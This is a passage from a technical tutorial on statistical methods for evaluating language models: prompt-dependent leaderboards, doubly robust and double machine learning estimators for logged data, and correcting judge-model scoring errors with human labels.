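The company can directly measure the effect on a prompt it already has, without a prediction model. Running the prompt 100 times through each version gives a standard error of at most 7 points. Causal forests are therefore most useful for ranking prompts the company has not run. It can then run the highest-ranked ones to check the predictions.

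### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Many comparisons of language models use human votes instead of scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns such votes into a ranking by giving each model i a score θᵢ:

P(users prefer j to i) = 1 / [1 + exp(θᵢ − θⱼ)]

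If the intervention replaces model i with model j, its effect on the log-odds scale is θⱼ − θᵢ. The ordinary leaderboard has one score per model, so it gives only an average effect.

There are too few votes to calculate a separate leaderboard for every kind of prompt. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen et al., 2025) reports that a stable ranking requires 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of prompts on Chatbot Arena ask for SQL database queries, so a ranking for SQL would require 500,000 to 800,000 votes across all prompts.

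Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 models. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes and tested its predictions on 41,507 others. Its improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over guessing. Averaging the predicted scores over 100 to 250 prompts on mathematics or in Chinese gave rankings close to those based on actual votes in those categories.

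They also used the predictions to send each new prompt to the model with the highest score. This tests heterogeneity well because sending prompts to different models can beat the best single model only if the best model depends on the prompt. Four such routers received 8,616 votes on the live site in January 2025, and all four scored higher than the best single model available to them. The best router led by 25 points, which corresponds to winning about 54% of votes against that model. Its true advantage is probably smaller, because it was not the largest of the four routers and Frick and colleagues attribute its unusually high score to chance.

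The predicted differences can be large. Compared with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-mini did much better on arithmetic and much worse on writing a suspenseful horror story. However, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* does not give confidence intervals for scores on single prompts, and the difficulty with embeddings applies here too. To check whether one model's advantage over another really varies across prompts, an evaluator can treat the predicted difference in scores as S(x) and test it on votes not used for training.

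### How uncertain the rankings are

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use a simpler model that does allow confidence intervals. Each language model's score is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each feature of the prompt:

θᵢ(x) = β₀ᵢ + xβᵢ

They calculate intervals for the differences between models, widened so that all the relevant intervals are likely to contain the true differences at once, and then convert these into a range of possible ranks for each model. If two of ten models are clearly better than a given model and five are clearly worse, its rank lies between 3 and 5.

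They applied this to the votes between ten models in a Chatbot Arena dataset, which has about 140,000 votes on all models and ten tags for prompt type. The table gives the estimated ranks of four of the models, with 95% intervals, on prompts with only one tag.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Problem solving | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (1–8) | 3 (2–9) |
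| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 9 (6–10) | 1 (1–1) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 2 (1–8) | 10 (6–10) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10–10) | 8 (1–10) | 8 (2–10) |

Across the ten models and ten tags, the intervals contain an average of 6.8 of the ten possible ranks. Only two of the 100 intervals contain a single rank. For a typical tag, four or five models could be the best, so most of the differences in a leaderboard by prompt type could be noise.

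Some differences are nevertheless clear. Grok-4 ranks first on prompts tagged for specificity and no higher than sixth on problem solving. The contrast is stronger for prompts with several tags. On complex coding prompts, Grok-4 is last and Qwen-Max is between first and third, while on creative prompts Grok-4 is first and Qwen-Max is between fourth and tenth. With 100 intervals at the 95% level, about five could be wrong, but more than one would have to be wrong to explain why these two models switch order.

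As with subgroup effects, overlapping intervals do not show that two prompt types have the same ranking. To learn whether Grok-4's advantage over Qwen-Max depends on a tag, an analyst should test the difference between their coefficients for that tag. This interaction test can be significant even when the ranks are very uncertain, because ranks among ten models depend on many comparisons at once. The company has only two versions to compare, so it would need just one difference for each type of prompt.

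The intervals also depend on the model's assumption that the effects of tags add up, which means that being a coding prompt matters equally for simple and complex requests. Avelar Menendez and colleagues leave out ties and treat the turns of a conversation as independent votes. Those votes usually come from the same user on the same topic, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals suggest.

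In a second dataset, with five older models, they let the scores depend on prompt length. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens, the first, second and last places were certain. Above 240 tokens, the model in last place could have had any rank, and above 1,127 tokens, so could all five. Scores in this analysis change linearly with length, so a small error in a slope becomes a large error for long prompts, and an evaluator interested in those prompts needs to collect votes on them.

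Intervals for single prompts are possible with stronger assumptions. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, first use many scores from judge models to describe every prompt and every language model in terms of ten underlying skills. They then use far fewer human votes to estimate how much people value each skill. Using all the human votes in their LMArena dataset, they compared Llama-3.3-70b with the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro. Llama was significantly better on about 8% of prompts, and on another 24% the interval for the difference between the models included zero.

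The dataset has nearly 5,000 votes, one per prompt, spread over ten models. An average pair of models therefore has about 110 votes, and most of the prompts have no vote comparing these two models. The intervals can be narrow only because the method assumes that ten skills are enough and ignores any error in estimating them from the judges' scores. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that judges can provide enough scores to make that error negligible, but more scores would not help if people care about something that the ten skills leave out.

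They also conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on the combined 32% of prompts with no loss in performance. This does not follow for the 24% whose intervals include zero, because those intervals may also include a large advantage for Gemini. To support the claim, they would have to decide how large a loss is acceptable and count only the prompts for which the interval rules out a larger one.

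## Orthogonal estimators for logged data

Logs of ordinary use have only one response per request, so they contain no paired differences. The factors that influenced whether a user, a router or a past policy chose one version over the other often affect the outcome too. Orthogonal estimators can correct for this confounding if the logs record those factors.

The company can study refusals without these estimators by running a random sample of logged requests through both models. It needs the logged outcomes when a rerun cannot reproduce them. This can happen when the score is a user's reaction, such as whether they accepted a piece of code, when the provider has withdrawn the old model, or when an agent worked on a website that has since changed.

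### A raw comparison with the wrong sign

In a second invented example, the company writes a new system prompt, and its router uses it mainly for requests that look hard. Half the requests are hard, and the router uses the new system prompt for 80% of them and for 20% of the easy ones. The score is 1 if the user reports that the response solved the problem.

| | Hard | Easy | True average | Average in the logs |
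|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the old system prompt | 40% | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| Success with the new system prompt | 50% | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Difference | +10 points | 0 points | +5 points | −22 points |

The new system prompt helps, but it looks harmful in the logs because 80% of the requests that received it were hard, compared with 20% of the others. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of version and the outcome. With 10,000 independent requests, the 95% interval for the raw difference would be about −24 to −20 points, and more data would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

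Any correction relies on two conditions. The first, no unmeasured confounding, is that among requests with the same recorded features, the choice of version is unrelated to how well either version would have done. The second, overlap, is that every kind of request has some chance of receiving each version. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether a router's logs contain enough information to satisfy the first condition.

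### The doubly robust score

If difficulty were a single yes/no feature, the company could compare the versions separately on hard and easy requests and average the two differences. In real logs, difficulty depends on the wording, the topic and the user's history, so the company has to estimate it with models. These models estimate nuisance functions, which are needed to calculate the effect but are not of interest themselves.

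One nuisance function is the expected outcome, which is the success rate of requests with features x. It is μ₁(x) under the new version and μ₀(x) under the old one. The other nuisance function is the propensity score, p(x), which is the probability that a request with features x receives the new version. For hard requests, μ₁ is 50%, μ₀ is 40% and p is 80%.

Either function would be enough if the company knew it exactly. It could average μ₁ − μ₀ over all requests, or it could weight each outcome by one over the probability of the version that the request received. The doubly robust score combines the two:

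score = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + D × [Y − μ₁(X)] / p(X) − (1 − D) × [Y − μ₀(X)] / [1 − p(X)]

Here D is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The score starts with the predicted effect and corrects it by the prediction error for the version that ran. If μ₁ is too high, the new version's outcomes fall short of the prediction on average, and the correction lowers the estimate. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to errors from versions that were rare for that kind of request.

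A hard request that received the old system prompt has a score of 0.10 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.10, or 210 points, if it failed and −290 points if it succeeded. One that received the new system prompt has a score of −52.5 points if it failed and 72.5 points if it succeeded. A single score is not very informative on its own, but the average over all hard requests is exactly 10 points.

For logged data, these scores take the place of paired differences. Their mean over all requests estimates the average effect, and their mean within a subgroup estimates the conditional effect. The company can use the same interaction tests and clustered standard errors as before. With 10,000 independent requests, the estimates would be:

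| | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 5 points | 1.0 points |
| Hard | 10 points | 1.7 points |
| Easy | 0 points | 1.1 points |
| Hard minus easy | 10 points | 2.0 points |

If all hard requests were equally likely to succeed, and likewise all easy ones, running about 3,200 requests through both versions would estimate the average effect as precisely as the logs do. Using the logs requires no new runs, but each logged request provides less information about the effect.

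The average effect over all requests may not be what the company needs. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) also estimates the average effect on the treated, which here are the requests that received the new system prompt. That effect is 8 points, because most of those requests were hard. The company should expect an average gain of only 2 points from extending the new system prompt to the requests that still receive the old one.

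### Errors that enter only as a product

In practice the company has only estimates of the nuisance functions, written with a hat. Among requests with features x, a share p receive the new version, and their outcomes differ from the prediction by μ₁ − μ̂₁ on average. The correction therefore adds p(μ₁ − μ̂₁)/p̂. If p̂ is right, this exactly cancels the error in μ̂₁. The same argument applies to the old version, so the total bias is

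bias = (p − p̂) × [ (μ₁ − μ̂₁)/p̂ + (μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − p̂) ]

The score is called doubly robust because the bias is zero if either the probability model or the outcome model is right. In the invented example, the estimate would still be the correct +5 points if only one of the two models included difficulty. If neither did, the estimate would be −22 points, the same as the raw comparison.

Both models are usually slightly wrong. For example, the outcome model might estimate the new version's success rate on hard requests at 60% when the true rate is 50%, and the probability model might estimate p at 75% when it is 80%.

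| Method | Estimated effect on hard requests | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 20.0 points | +10.0 points |
| Weighting only | 21.3 points | +11.3 points |
| Doubly robust score | 9.3 points | −0.7 points |

Halving both errors would cut the last bias to about a quarter, or −0.2 points. An estimator with this property is called orthogonal, meaning that a small error in either nuisance function has no first-order effect on the estimate. It is also called Neyman orthogonal, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced scores with this property in 1959. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016) combined these scores with machine learning, and the general method is now known as double or debiased machine learning.

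For a valid confidence interval, the bias has to shrink faster than the standard error, which is proportional to n^(−1/2). This happens if the errors in both nuisance functions shrink faster than n^(−1/4), because their product then shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). For 10,000 requests, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and n^(−1/2) is 0.01, so errors of 10 percentage points in both functions could cause a bias roughly as large as the standard error. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) uses the same property to get valid intervals from machine-learning models that converge more slowly than n^(−1/2).

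One function can be less accurate if the other is more accurate. If the router records the probability it used for each request, p has no error, and a poor outcome model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Logging these probabilities therefore helps more than most improvements to the models.

Without it, nobody can guarantee that the errors are small enough. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, warn that standard machine-learning methods may not meet the rate condition. They reanalysed a study of how pay for an online task affects how quickly workers take it, adjusting for the text of the task description. Reasonable choices of machine-learning method gave estimates different enough to change the conclusion. The company should try several methods, compare their prediction errors on held-out requests, and publish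 the range of estimated effects.

### Cross-fitting by cluster

Overfitting can still distort an orthogonal estimate. A flexible model can almost memorise the outcomes in its training data, so its prediction errors for those requests are close to zero. The correction in the score then nearly disappears, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the outcome model. Cross-fitting avoids this by calculating each request's score with models trained on other requests.

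As with templates in the previous section, each fold must contain whole clusters, so the company should keep all of a user's requests in one fold. It should also cluster the standard errors by user. Ahrens and colleagues point out that the random division into folds affects the estimate, here too, so the company should repeat the division several times.

### Estimating conditional effects

Estimating how an effect varies by fitting a separate outcome model for each version and subtracting one from the other can produce differences that do not exist. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) shows this in a simulation with 1,000 observations. The outcome followed the same complicated curve with and without treatment, so the effect was zero everywhere, but the probability of treatment was 10% in one half of the covariate's range and 90% in the other.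 Each model fitted badly where it had few observations, so the difference between them looked like a varying effect.

Kennedy's alternative, the DR-learner, has three steps.

1. Estimate p on one part of the data, and μ₁ and μ₀ on a second part.
2. Calculate the doubly robust score for every observation in a third part.
3. Use any suitable regression method to predict the scores from the features.

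The analyst can then swap the roles of the three parts and average the results. Across 500 repetitions of the simulation, the doubly robust method had about 100 times less squared bias than subtraction and nearly 20 times less variance than weighting alone.

Kennedy proves that, if the final regression is reasonably stable, its error is at most of the same order as the error of an ideal regression on the true scores, plus a term that depends on the product of the nuisance errors. The DR-learner can therefore work well when success rates depend on the prompt in a complicated way but the effect does not. To test the DR-learner's predictions, the company can use them as S(x) from the previous section and average the doubly robust scores within the sorted groups.

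The R-learner, which Nie and Wager developed, uses residuals instead. Let m(x) be the expected outcome when the version is unknown, which is 48% for hard requests (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40%). The R-learner chooses the function h that minimises

sum over requests of [ (Y − m(X)) − h(X) × (D − p(X)) ]²

Hard requests with the new system prompt succeed 2 percentage points more often than m, and D − p is 0.2 for them. Hard requests with the old system prompt succeed 8 percentage points less often than m, and D − p is −0.8 for them. The line through these two points has a slope of 10 percentage points, which is the conditional effect.

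The R-learner is orthogonal but not doubly robust. If m is right and p̂ is wrong, its estimate for a given kind of request is the true effect multiplied by

p(1 − p) / [ p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)² ]

If p̂ were 50% for every request, the R-learner's estimate for hard requests would be 6.4 points instead of 10. The DR-learner would still give 10 if its outcome models were correct. The R-learner does better when the company knows p exactly, because it then needs only one outcome model and can tolerate errors in it.

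Analysts often replace h(x) in the R-learner with a single number, which reduces it to a regression of one set of residuals on the other. If the effect varies, this regression estimates a weighted average effect rather than the ordinary average. Each kind of request gets a weight of p(1 − p), so the estimate mostly reflects requests that could easily have received either version.

In the invented example, p(1 − p) is 0.16 for both hard and easy requests, so the regression still estimates 5 points. If the router gave the new system prompt to 95% of hard requests, their weight would fall to 0.0475 and the regression would estimate 2.3 points, although the true average effect would still be 5. Researchers who use this regression should state which average they are reporting, or use doubly robust scores instead.

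### Causal Prompt Optimization

*Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses double machine learning to choose the best instructions for each question. Its method, Causal Prompt Optimization, converts questions and instructions into embeddings and reduces each one to 10 to 40 numbers. The numbers for the instructions are the treatment. The method predicts both the score and the treatment from the question, then fits a causal forest to the residuals to estimate how the effect of the instructions depends on the question. A search then generates new instructions and keeps those with the highest predicted effect.

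The paper presents this as a way to remove confounding from historical logs, but its experiments have no confounding because the choice of instruction does not depend on the question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Chen and colleagues ran all 201 instructions on all 185 questions, which gives 37,185 results. The other two datasets, on data visualisation and data analysis, also pair every instruction with every question.

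They compared their estimator with a model that predicts scores directly from both embeddings. They evaluated the two methods with Kendall's tau-b, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Dataset | Direct prediction | Causal estimator |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| VisEval (visualisation) | 0.098 | 0.128 |
| DABench (data analysis) | 0.135 | 0.151 |

The causal estimator ranks better on all three, but both rankings are weak. Without ties, a value of 0.061 would mean that 53% of pairs are in the right order. The improvement probably comes from subtracting each question's difficulty, which removes variation that does not help rank instructions. Direct prediction did better on smaller samples of the MATH data, with 22,000 or 26,000 results.

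The final accuracy figures are also less conclusive than the paper suggests. On 300 MATH problems, Causal Prompt Optimization solved 270, the best competing method 268 and a simple human-written prompt 265. Even if Causal Prompt Optimization solved all 265 problems that the human prompt solved, plus 5 more, the P value for the difference would be 0.06. Its gains over the human prompt were larger on the other two datasets, at 4.5 points on 400 visualisation questions and 11.3 points on 90 data-analysis questions, but it led the best competing method by only 1.5 and 3 points.

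In the main text, Chen and colleagues do not report confidence intervals for the estimated effects or test their coverage. They could test coverage by deleting results from their complete grid so that elaborate instructions remained mostly on hard questions, then checking how often intervals from the remaining data contained the effect in the complete grid. This would also show whether the method removes confounding.

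### Prompt edits in optimisation logs

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) uses logs in which the choice of treatment depended on earlier results. The main data are 2,095 consecutive revisions made by DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts to improve accuracy. For each feature, such as the amount of redundant information, Gong and Wen compared revisions that increased it with those that did not. They used the state of the prompt before each revision to estimate the probability of an increase, then weighted the revisions based on that probability.

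Of 60 combinations of feature and task type, 11 had P values below 0.05, and 2 remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On sequential tasks, accuracy gains were 6.0 points smaller for revisions that added redundant information than for other revisions. Gains were 6.2 points larger for revisions that encouraged the model to monitor its own reasoning. In a separate set of 15 tests on inserted phrases, reminders such as "make sure to" were associated with gains 10.3 points smaller in mathematics, and requests for brevity with gains 8.3 points smaller in logic.

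Gong and Wen rightly call these results adjusted associations, not causal effects. The optimiser tends to add reminders after a prompt has failed, but their probability model does not include the history of failures. Many revisions also change several features at once. Finally, the analysis uses weighting alone, with no outcome model to compensate for errors in the probabilities.

The statistical evidence is weak too. The standard errors come from resampling combinations of dataset and language model. With two datasets in a task type and five language models, there are at most ten combinations, which is too few for reliable P values. The mathematics result comes mostly from one dataset. The finding on redundant information also conflicts with the paper's own check. Word count, the text-based counterpart of redundant information, has an association of +9.7 points on the same tasks, although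 the paper describes the two measures as agreeing.

An experiment could settle the question without logs. The prompts and benchmarks still exist, so a researcher could add "make sure to" reminders to a random half of the prompts and measure the change in accuracy.

### When the features reveal the version

Suppose the company embeds each logged conversation, including the system prompt, and uses the embedding to adjust for difficulty. The embedding will show which system prompt was in use, so the estimated p will be close to 0 or 1 for every request. Overlap then fails because no request has a comparable one with the other version.

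The first check is to plot the estimated probabilities separately for each version and see how well the model predicts the version on held-out requests. If it is nearly always right, the company should repeat the check using only the information the router had. If accuracy then falls, the embedding was revealing the version, and the company can fix this by embedding only the user's request. If the model is still nearly always right, the router follows an almost fixed rule, and no estimator can make up for the missing comparisons.

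Weak overlap can make estimates very imprecise even when estimation is still possible. If the router gave the new system prompt to 99% of hard requests instead of 80%, the standard error for those requests would rise from 1.7 to 7.0 points. Analysts often drop requests with an extreme probability of getting the new prompt, for example below 10% or above 90%. The estimate then covers only the remaining requests, so the company should report which kinds it dropped.

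Chen and colleagues blame poor overlap for the drop in accuracy when they kept more of the question embedding. That is unlikely, because every question in their data received every set of instructions. Overfitting is a more plausible reason.

The problem is harder when the treatment is a property of the text itself, such as its tone. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) generated texts while strengthening one internal feature of a language model by varying amounts. They wanted to estimate that feature's effect while adjusting for anything else that changed, but embeddings of the full texts predicted the treatment almost perfectly. They therefore predicted each dimension of the embedding from the treatment and kept only the residuals.

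This restores overlap, but it can remove the information needed to adjust for confounding. Suppose strengthening the feature also makes the texts more formal. Subtracting each group's average removes the difference in formality from the embedding but not from the texts. In a linear regression, adjusting for features that have the same average in both groups leaves the raw difference in average outcomes unchanged, including the part due to formality.

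Feldman and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ measures how much the texts' other properties still differ between the groups after adjustment, and L measures how strongly the outcome responds to those properties. An analyst who has not measured them cannot check whether δ is small.

Their simulations used texts from three datasets and a true average effect of 5. Residualising greatly reduced both the bias and the typical error, though the main text does not report coverage. But they generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings, which guaranteed that those embeddings contained everything needed for the adjustment. The results therefore show that using full embeddings can make estimates much worse, but they are weaker evidence that residualised embeddings are sufficient with real outcomes.

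### When the logs omit the user's intent

Now suppose users choose the system prompt themselves. Half of the easy requests come from experts, who succeed 95% of the time with either version, and half from novices, who succeed 85% of the time. Experts choose the new version for 32% of their requests and novices for 8%. Overall, 90% of easy requests still succeed and 20% still use the new version.

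If the logs do not record expertise, the new version appears to raise success on easy requests by 3.75 points, although its true effect is zero. With 5,000 easy requests, the 95% interval would run from about 2 to 6 points. Neither double robustness nor a better machine-learning method would help, because both nuisance functions would still omit expertise.

The company cannot prove from the logs that such a feature is absent, but it can look for signs of one. It can estimate the "effect" of the new version on something that happened earlier, such as the user's success rate in the previous month. In this example, users who later chose the new version would already have been ahead by nearly 4 points. The company can also automatically score some logged requests, estimate the effect on that score from the logs, and run a random sample of the requests through both versions. If the two estimates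 disagree, the adjustment is missing something.

When software makes the choice partly at random, better logging can solve the problem. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose recording an alternative that the system could have shown but did not, along with the relative probability of the two. Suppose the company wants to know whether warnings in responses annoy users. For each request it generates two responses, shows one at random and logs both. It then compares two groups of users:

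- those who saw a warning when the other response had none
- those who saw no warning when the other response had one

Chance alone decided which group each of these users joined, so the groups have the same mix of intents even though nobody recorded the intents. The analyst should leave out pairs in which both responses or neither had a warning, because they contain no comparison. The result is the effect of receiving a response with a warning as the model normally writes one, including the effect of extra length if such responses tend to be longer.

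If the company logged only the response it showed, it can often estimate how likely a warning was by rerunning the same model on the same request. Athey and colleagues recommend repeating the run until the observed result, warning or no warning, has occurred r times. The number of runs divided by r is then an unbiased estimate of one over that result's probability, which is the weight the analysis needs. With a fixed number of runs, the estimated weight tends to be too large.

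These reruns must come from the same model, system prompt and temperature as the original response. To check this, the company can group requests by how often the reruns contain a warning. In a group where 30% of the reruns have one, about 30% of the original responses should too.

The method cannot recover the reasons behind a user's choice of version, because nobody can rerun the user. In those cases, the company could randomly assign the version for a small share of users and compare the result with the estimate from the logs.

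### Features measured after the choice

The rule against grouping prompts by their responses also applies to the features in the nuisance functions. The rule is easy to break with logged data because logs store everything about a conversation together. Using the number of follow-up messages as a feature would break the rule, for example, because that number depends on whether the first response worked.

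Difficulty labels can have the same problem. In the original example, suppose a language model labels each request after reading the whole conversation, and it labels every failure as hard. The "easy" group then contains only successes, so the estimated effect there is zero. In the "hard" group, the success rate is 49% with the new system prompt and 29% with the old one. The estimated effect on hard requests rises from 10 to 20 points, and the estimated average effect from 5 to 11.

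Restricting the data to successes causes a similar error. Athey and colleagues discuss analyses of recommendation systems that keep only the items users accepted and compare each with an alternative the system did not show. This comparison is biased even when the system chose at random which of the two to show, because acceptance is an outcome.

For each feature, the company should record when the system measured it and what text the measurement used. If the company can rerun some requests, it can also calculate the feature once with each version's response. A feature whose distribution changes with the version does not belong in either nuisance function.

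## Scoring errors that differ between subgroups

The company's refusal rates come from a judge, a language model that labels each response as a refusal or not. If the judge makes more mistakes on medicine than on coding, or on the new model than on the old one, those mistakes can create a gap between the topics or hide a real one. Testing more prompts does not remove this error, because the mistakes do not average out.

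### Errors that depend on the topic

Two rates describe a judge that gives yes/no verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it marks as refusals, and specificity is the share of other responses that it marks as answers. If the true refusal rate is p, the judge reports

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When the judge is equally accurate on both versions of the model, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

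measured effect = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true effect

Suppose the fine-tuning raises refusals by 5 percentage points on both coding and medical prompts. A coding response either contains the code or does not, so the judge rarely mislabels it. Medical answers contain many warnings and referrals to a doctor, which makes refusals harder to recognise.

| | Coding | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
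| Sensitivity | 95% | 75% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| True effect | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Measured effect | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |

The judge's scoring errors produce this gap of 1.5 points, which would be statistically significant in a large enough suite. The same errors can also hide a real gap, since true effects of 6 points on medicine and 4 on coding would both be measured as 3.6.

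If the judge does better than chance, this kind of error cannot create an effect where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one. So if the measured rate rises in one topic and falls in the other, the true effects also have opposite signs. Dividing each measured effect by its topic's factor recovers the true effect, but it also divides the standard error by the same factor, which for medicine would increase it by two-thirds.

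### Errors that depend on the version

The more serious problem arises when the intervention changes the style of the responses and the judge's accuracy changes with it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one model for this reason. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, derives the measured effect in this case:

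measured effect = (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1) × true effect + (change in sensitivity) × p − (change in specificity) × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate for the new version. In Schultzberg's example, an update raises the share of good responses from 63% to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on the old version, but it recognises 3 percentage points fewer of the new version's good responses. The first term is 0.85 × 2, or 1.7 points, and the second is −0.03 × 65, or −1.95. A real improvement of 2 points therefore looks like a loss of 0.25.

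Specificity matters most for rare behaviours, because nearly every response is then one that the judge could wrongly flag. If both versions give harmful responses 1% of the time and the judge's specificity falls from 99% to 97%, the harm rate appears to rise by about 2 points, which is twice the true rate.

Fine-tuning can produce kinds of responses that a judge was not trained on. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained small models on harmless tasks and then sent them 1,840 unsafe requests. Some models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions replied with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An analyst relying only on its verdicts would have concluded that multiple-choice training damages safety,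 when the model had mostly lost the ability to answer.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) measured how scoring errors differ between prompts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic scorer recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. The scorer did well overall on 288 responses, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.916. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) under another. A test of whether the rates are equal across all six prompts has a P value of 0.11.

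A second audit is more convincing because it compares the same questions under different prompts. In the scorer's results, a follow-up prompt that expressed certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points more than a neutral one did. With reference labels for the same 300 pairs of responses, the difference was 2.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 7.8). The scorer's estimate was therefore 7.0 points higher (1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction with either set of labels. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the audit shows that agreement between two automatic scorers depends on the prompt, but not which scorer is right.

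### Correcting the judge with human labels

Suppose people label a random subset of the company's responses. For each combination of topic and version, which I will call a cell, the corrected refusal rate is

judge's average over all responses + average of (human − judge) over the labelled responses

The table shows invented results as percentages of all responses in each cell. They exclude sampling error in the labels to keep the arithmetic simple.

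| | Judge | Answers marked as refusals | Refusals missed | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, old model | 30% | 3% | 2% | 29% |
| Medicine, new model | 39% | 6% | 2% | 35% |
| Coding, old model | 10% | 2% | 1% | 9% |
| Coding, new model | 13% | 2% | 1% | 12% |

The new model adds more warnings to its medical answers, and the judge misclassifies some of these answers as refusals. Correcting for these errors reduces the effect on medicine from 9 points to 6 and leaves the effect on coding at 3, so the gap falls from 6 points to 3. The judge agrees with the human labels on 95% of responses, so the problem would not have been apparent from its overall accuracy.

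The correction must be separate for each combination of version and topic. If the company used one correction per version, averaged over topics, it would subtract 1 point from the old model's rates and 2.5 points from the new model's. Both effects would fall by 1.5 points, and the gap between them would still be 6 points. One correction per topic, averaged over versions, would leave both effects unchanged.

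This method, called prediction-powered inference, applies the doubly robust score from the previous section to missing labels. The judge is the outcome model, and the probability of labelling a response is the propensity score.

### How many labels the company needs

If people labelled every response, the correction would turn the judge's average into the human average exactly. With m random labels among the n responses in a cell, the only additional error comes from which responses they happened to label:

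Var(corrected rate) = Var(rate with every response labelled) + Var(human − judge) × (1/m − 1/n)

The last variance is roughly the share of responses on which the human and the judge disagree. For the gap between topics, the additional terms from all four cells are summed. Suppose the standard error of the gap would be 3.7 points if humans labelled every response, and each cell has 1,200 responses (600 prompts, each run twice).

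| Labels per cell | Total labels | Error added by labelling a subset | Standard error of the corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 6.0 points | 7.1 points |
| 150 | 600 | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 300 | 1,200 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 600 | 2,400 | 1.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,200 | 4,800 | 0 | 3.7 points |

The judge is still useful. Without it, 150 labels per cell would give a standard error of 7.1 points, no better than 50 labels per cell with it. But even with the judge, 150 labels per cell could not bring the standard error below 3.5 points, however many prompts the company added.

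The smallest subgroup determines how many labels are needed. Suppose 2% of the responses concern self-harm and the company labels 1,000 responses at random, half from each version. Only about 20 of these will concern self-harm, 10 from each version. If the disagreement variance is 0.06, the correction adds an error of 11 points to the estimated effect on self-harm prompts, but only 1.6 points to the effect on the rest. Reducing the 11 points to 3 takes about 270 labels if the company samples only from the self-harm responses, but more than 13,000 if it keeps sampling from the whole suite. The company should therefore set a number of labels for each cell instead of labelling a fixed percentage of all responses.

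An older correction estimates sensitivity and specificity from the human labels and solves the first equation in this section for p. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both rates. Its data requirements are at least as demanding. When Crayton applied this correction separately to two prompts with 48 labelled responses each, an apparent difference of 11.3 points fell to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) covers both corrections in a common framework and identifies error rates that vary with the input as an open problem.

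Human labels contain mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated sensitivity then measures the judge's agreement with the labeller rather than with the truth. Known human error rates can correct this, but only if the human and the judge err independently. Independence is doubtful here because a heavily hedged answer may mislead both. The company should at least write down what counts as a refusal and hide from the labellers which version produced each response.

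### Which responses people label

All of this assumes the company chose the labelled responses at random within each cell, but companies often send people the cases that were difficult for the judge. Crayton also ran an audit of 550 responses that deliberately included many hard cases, and the scorer's F1 score was 0.669 instead of 0.916. Such an audit is good for finding failures, but its average error shouldn't be used to correct the whole suite. If the company knows each response's probability of selection, it can fix this by dividing each human-minus-judge difference by that probability. Three recent methods relax or use the random-selection assumption in different ways.

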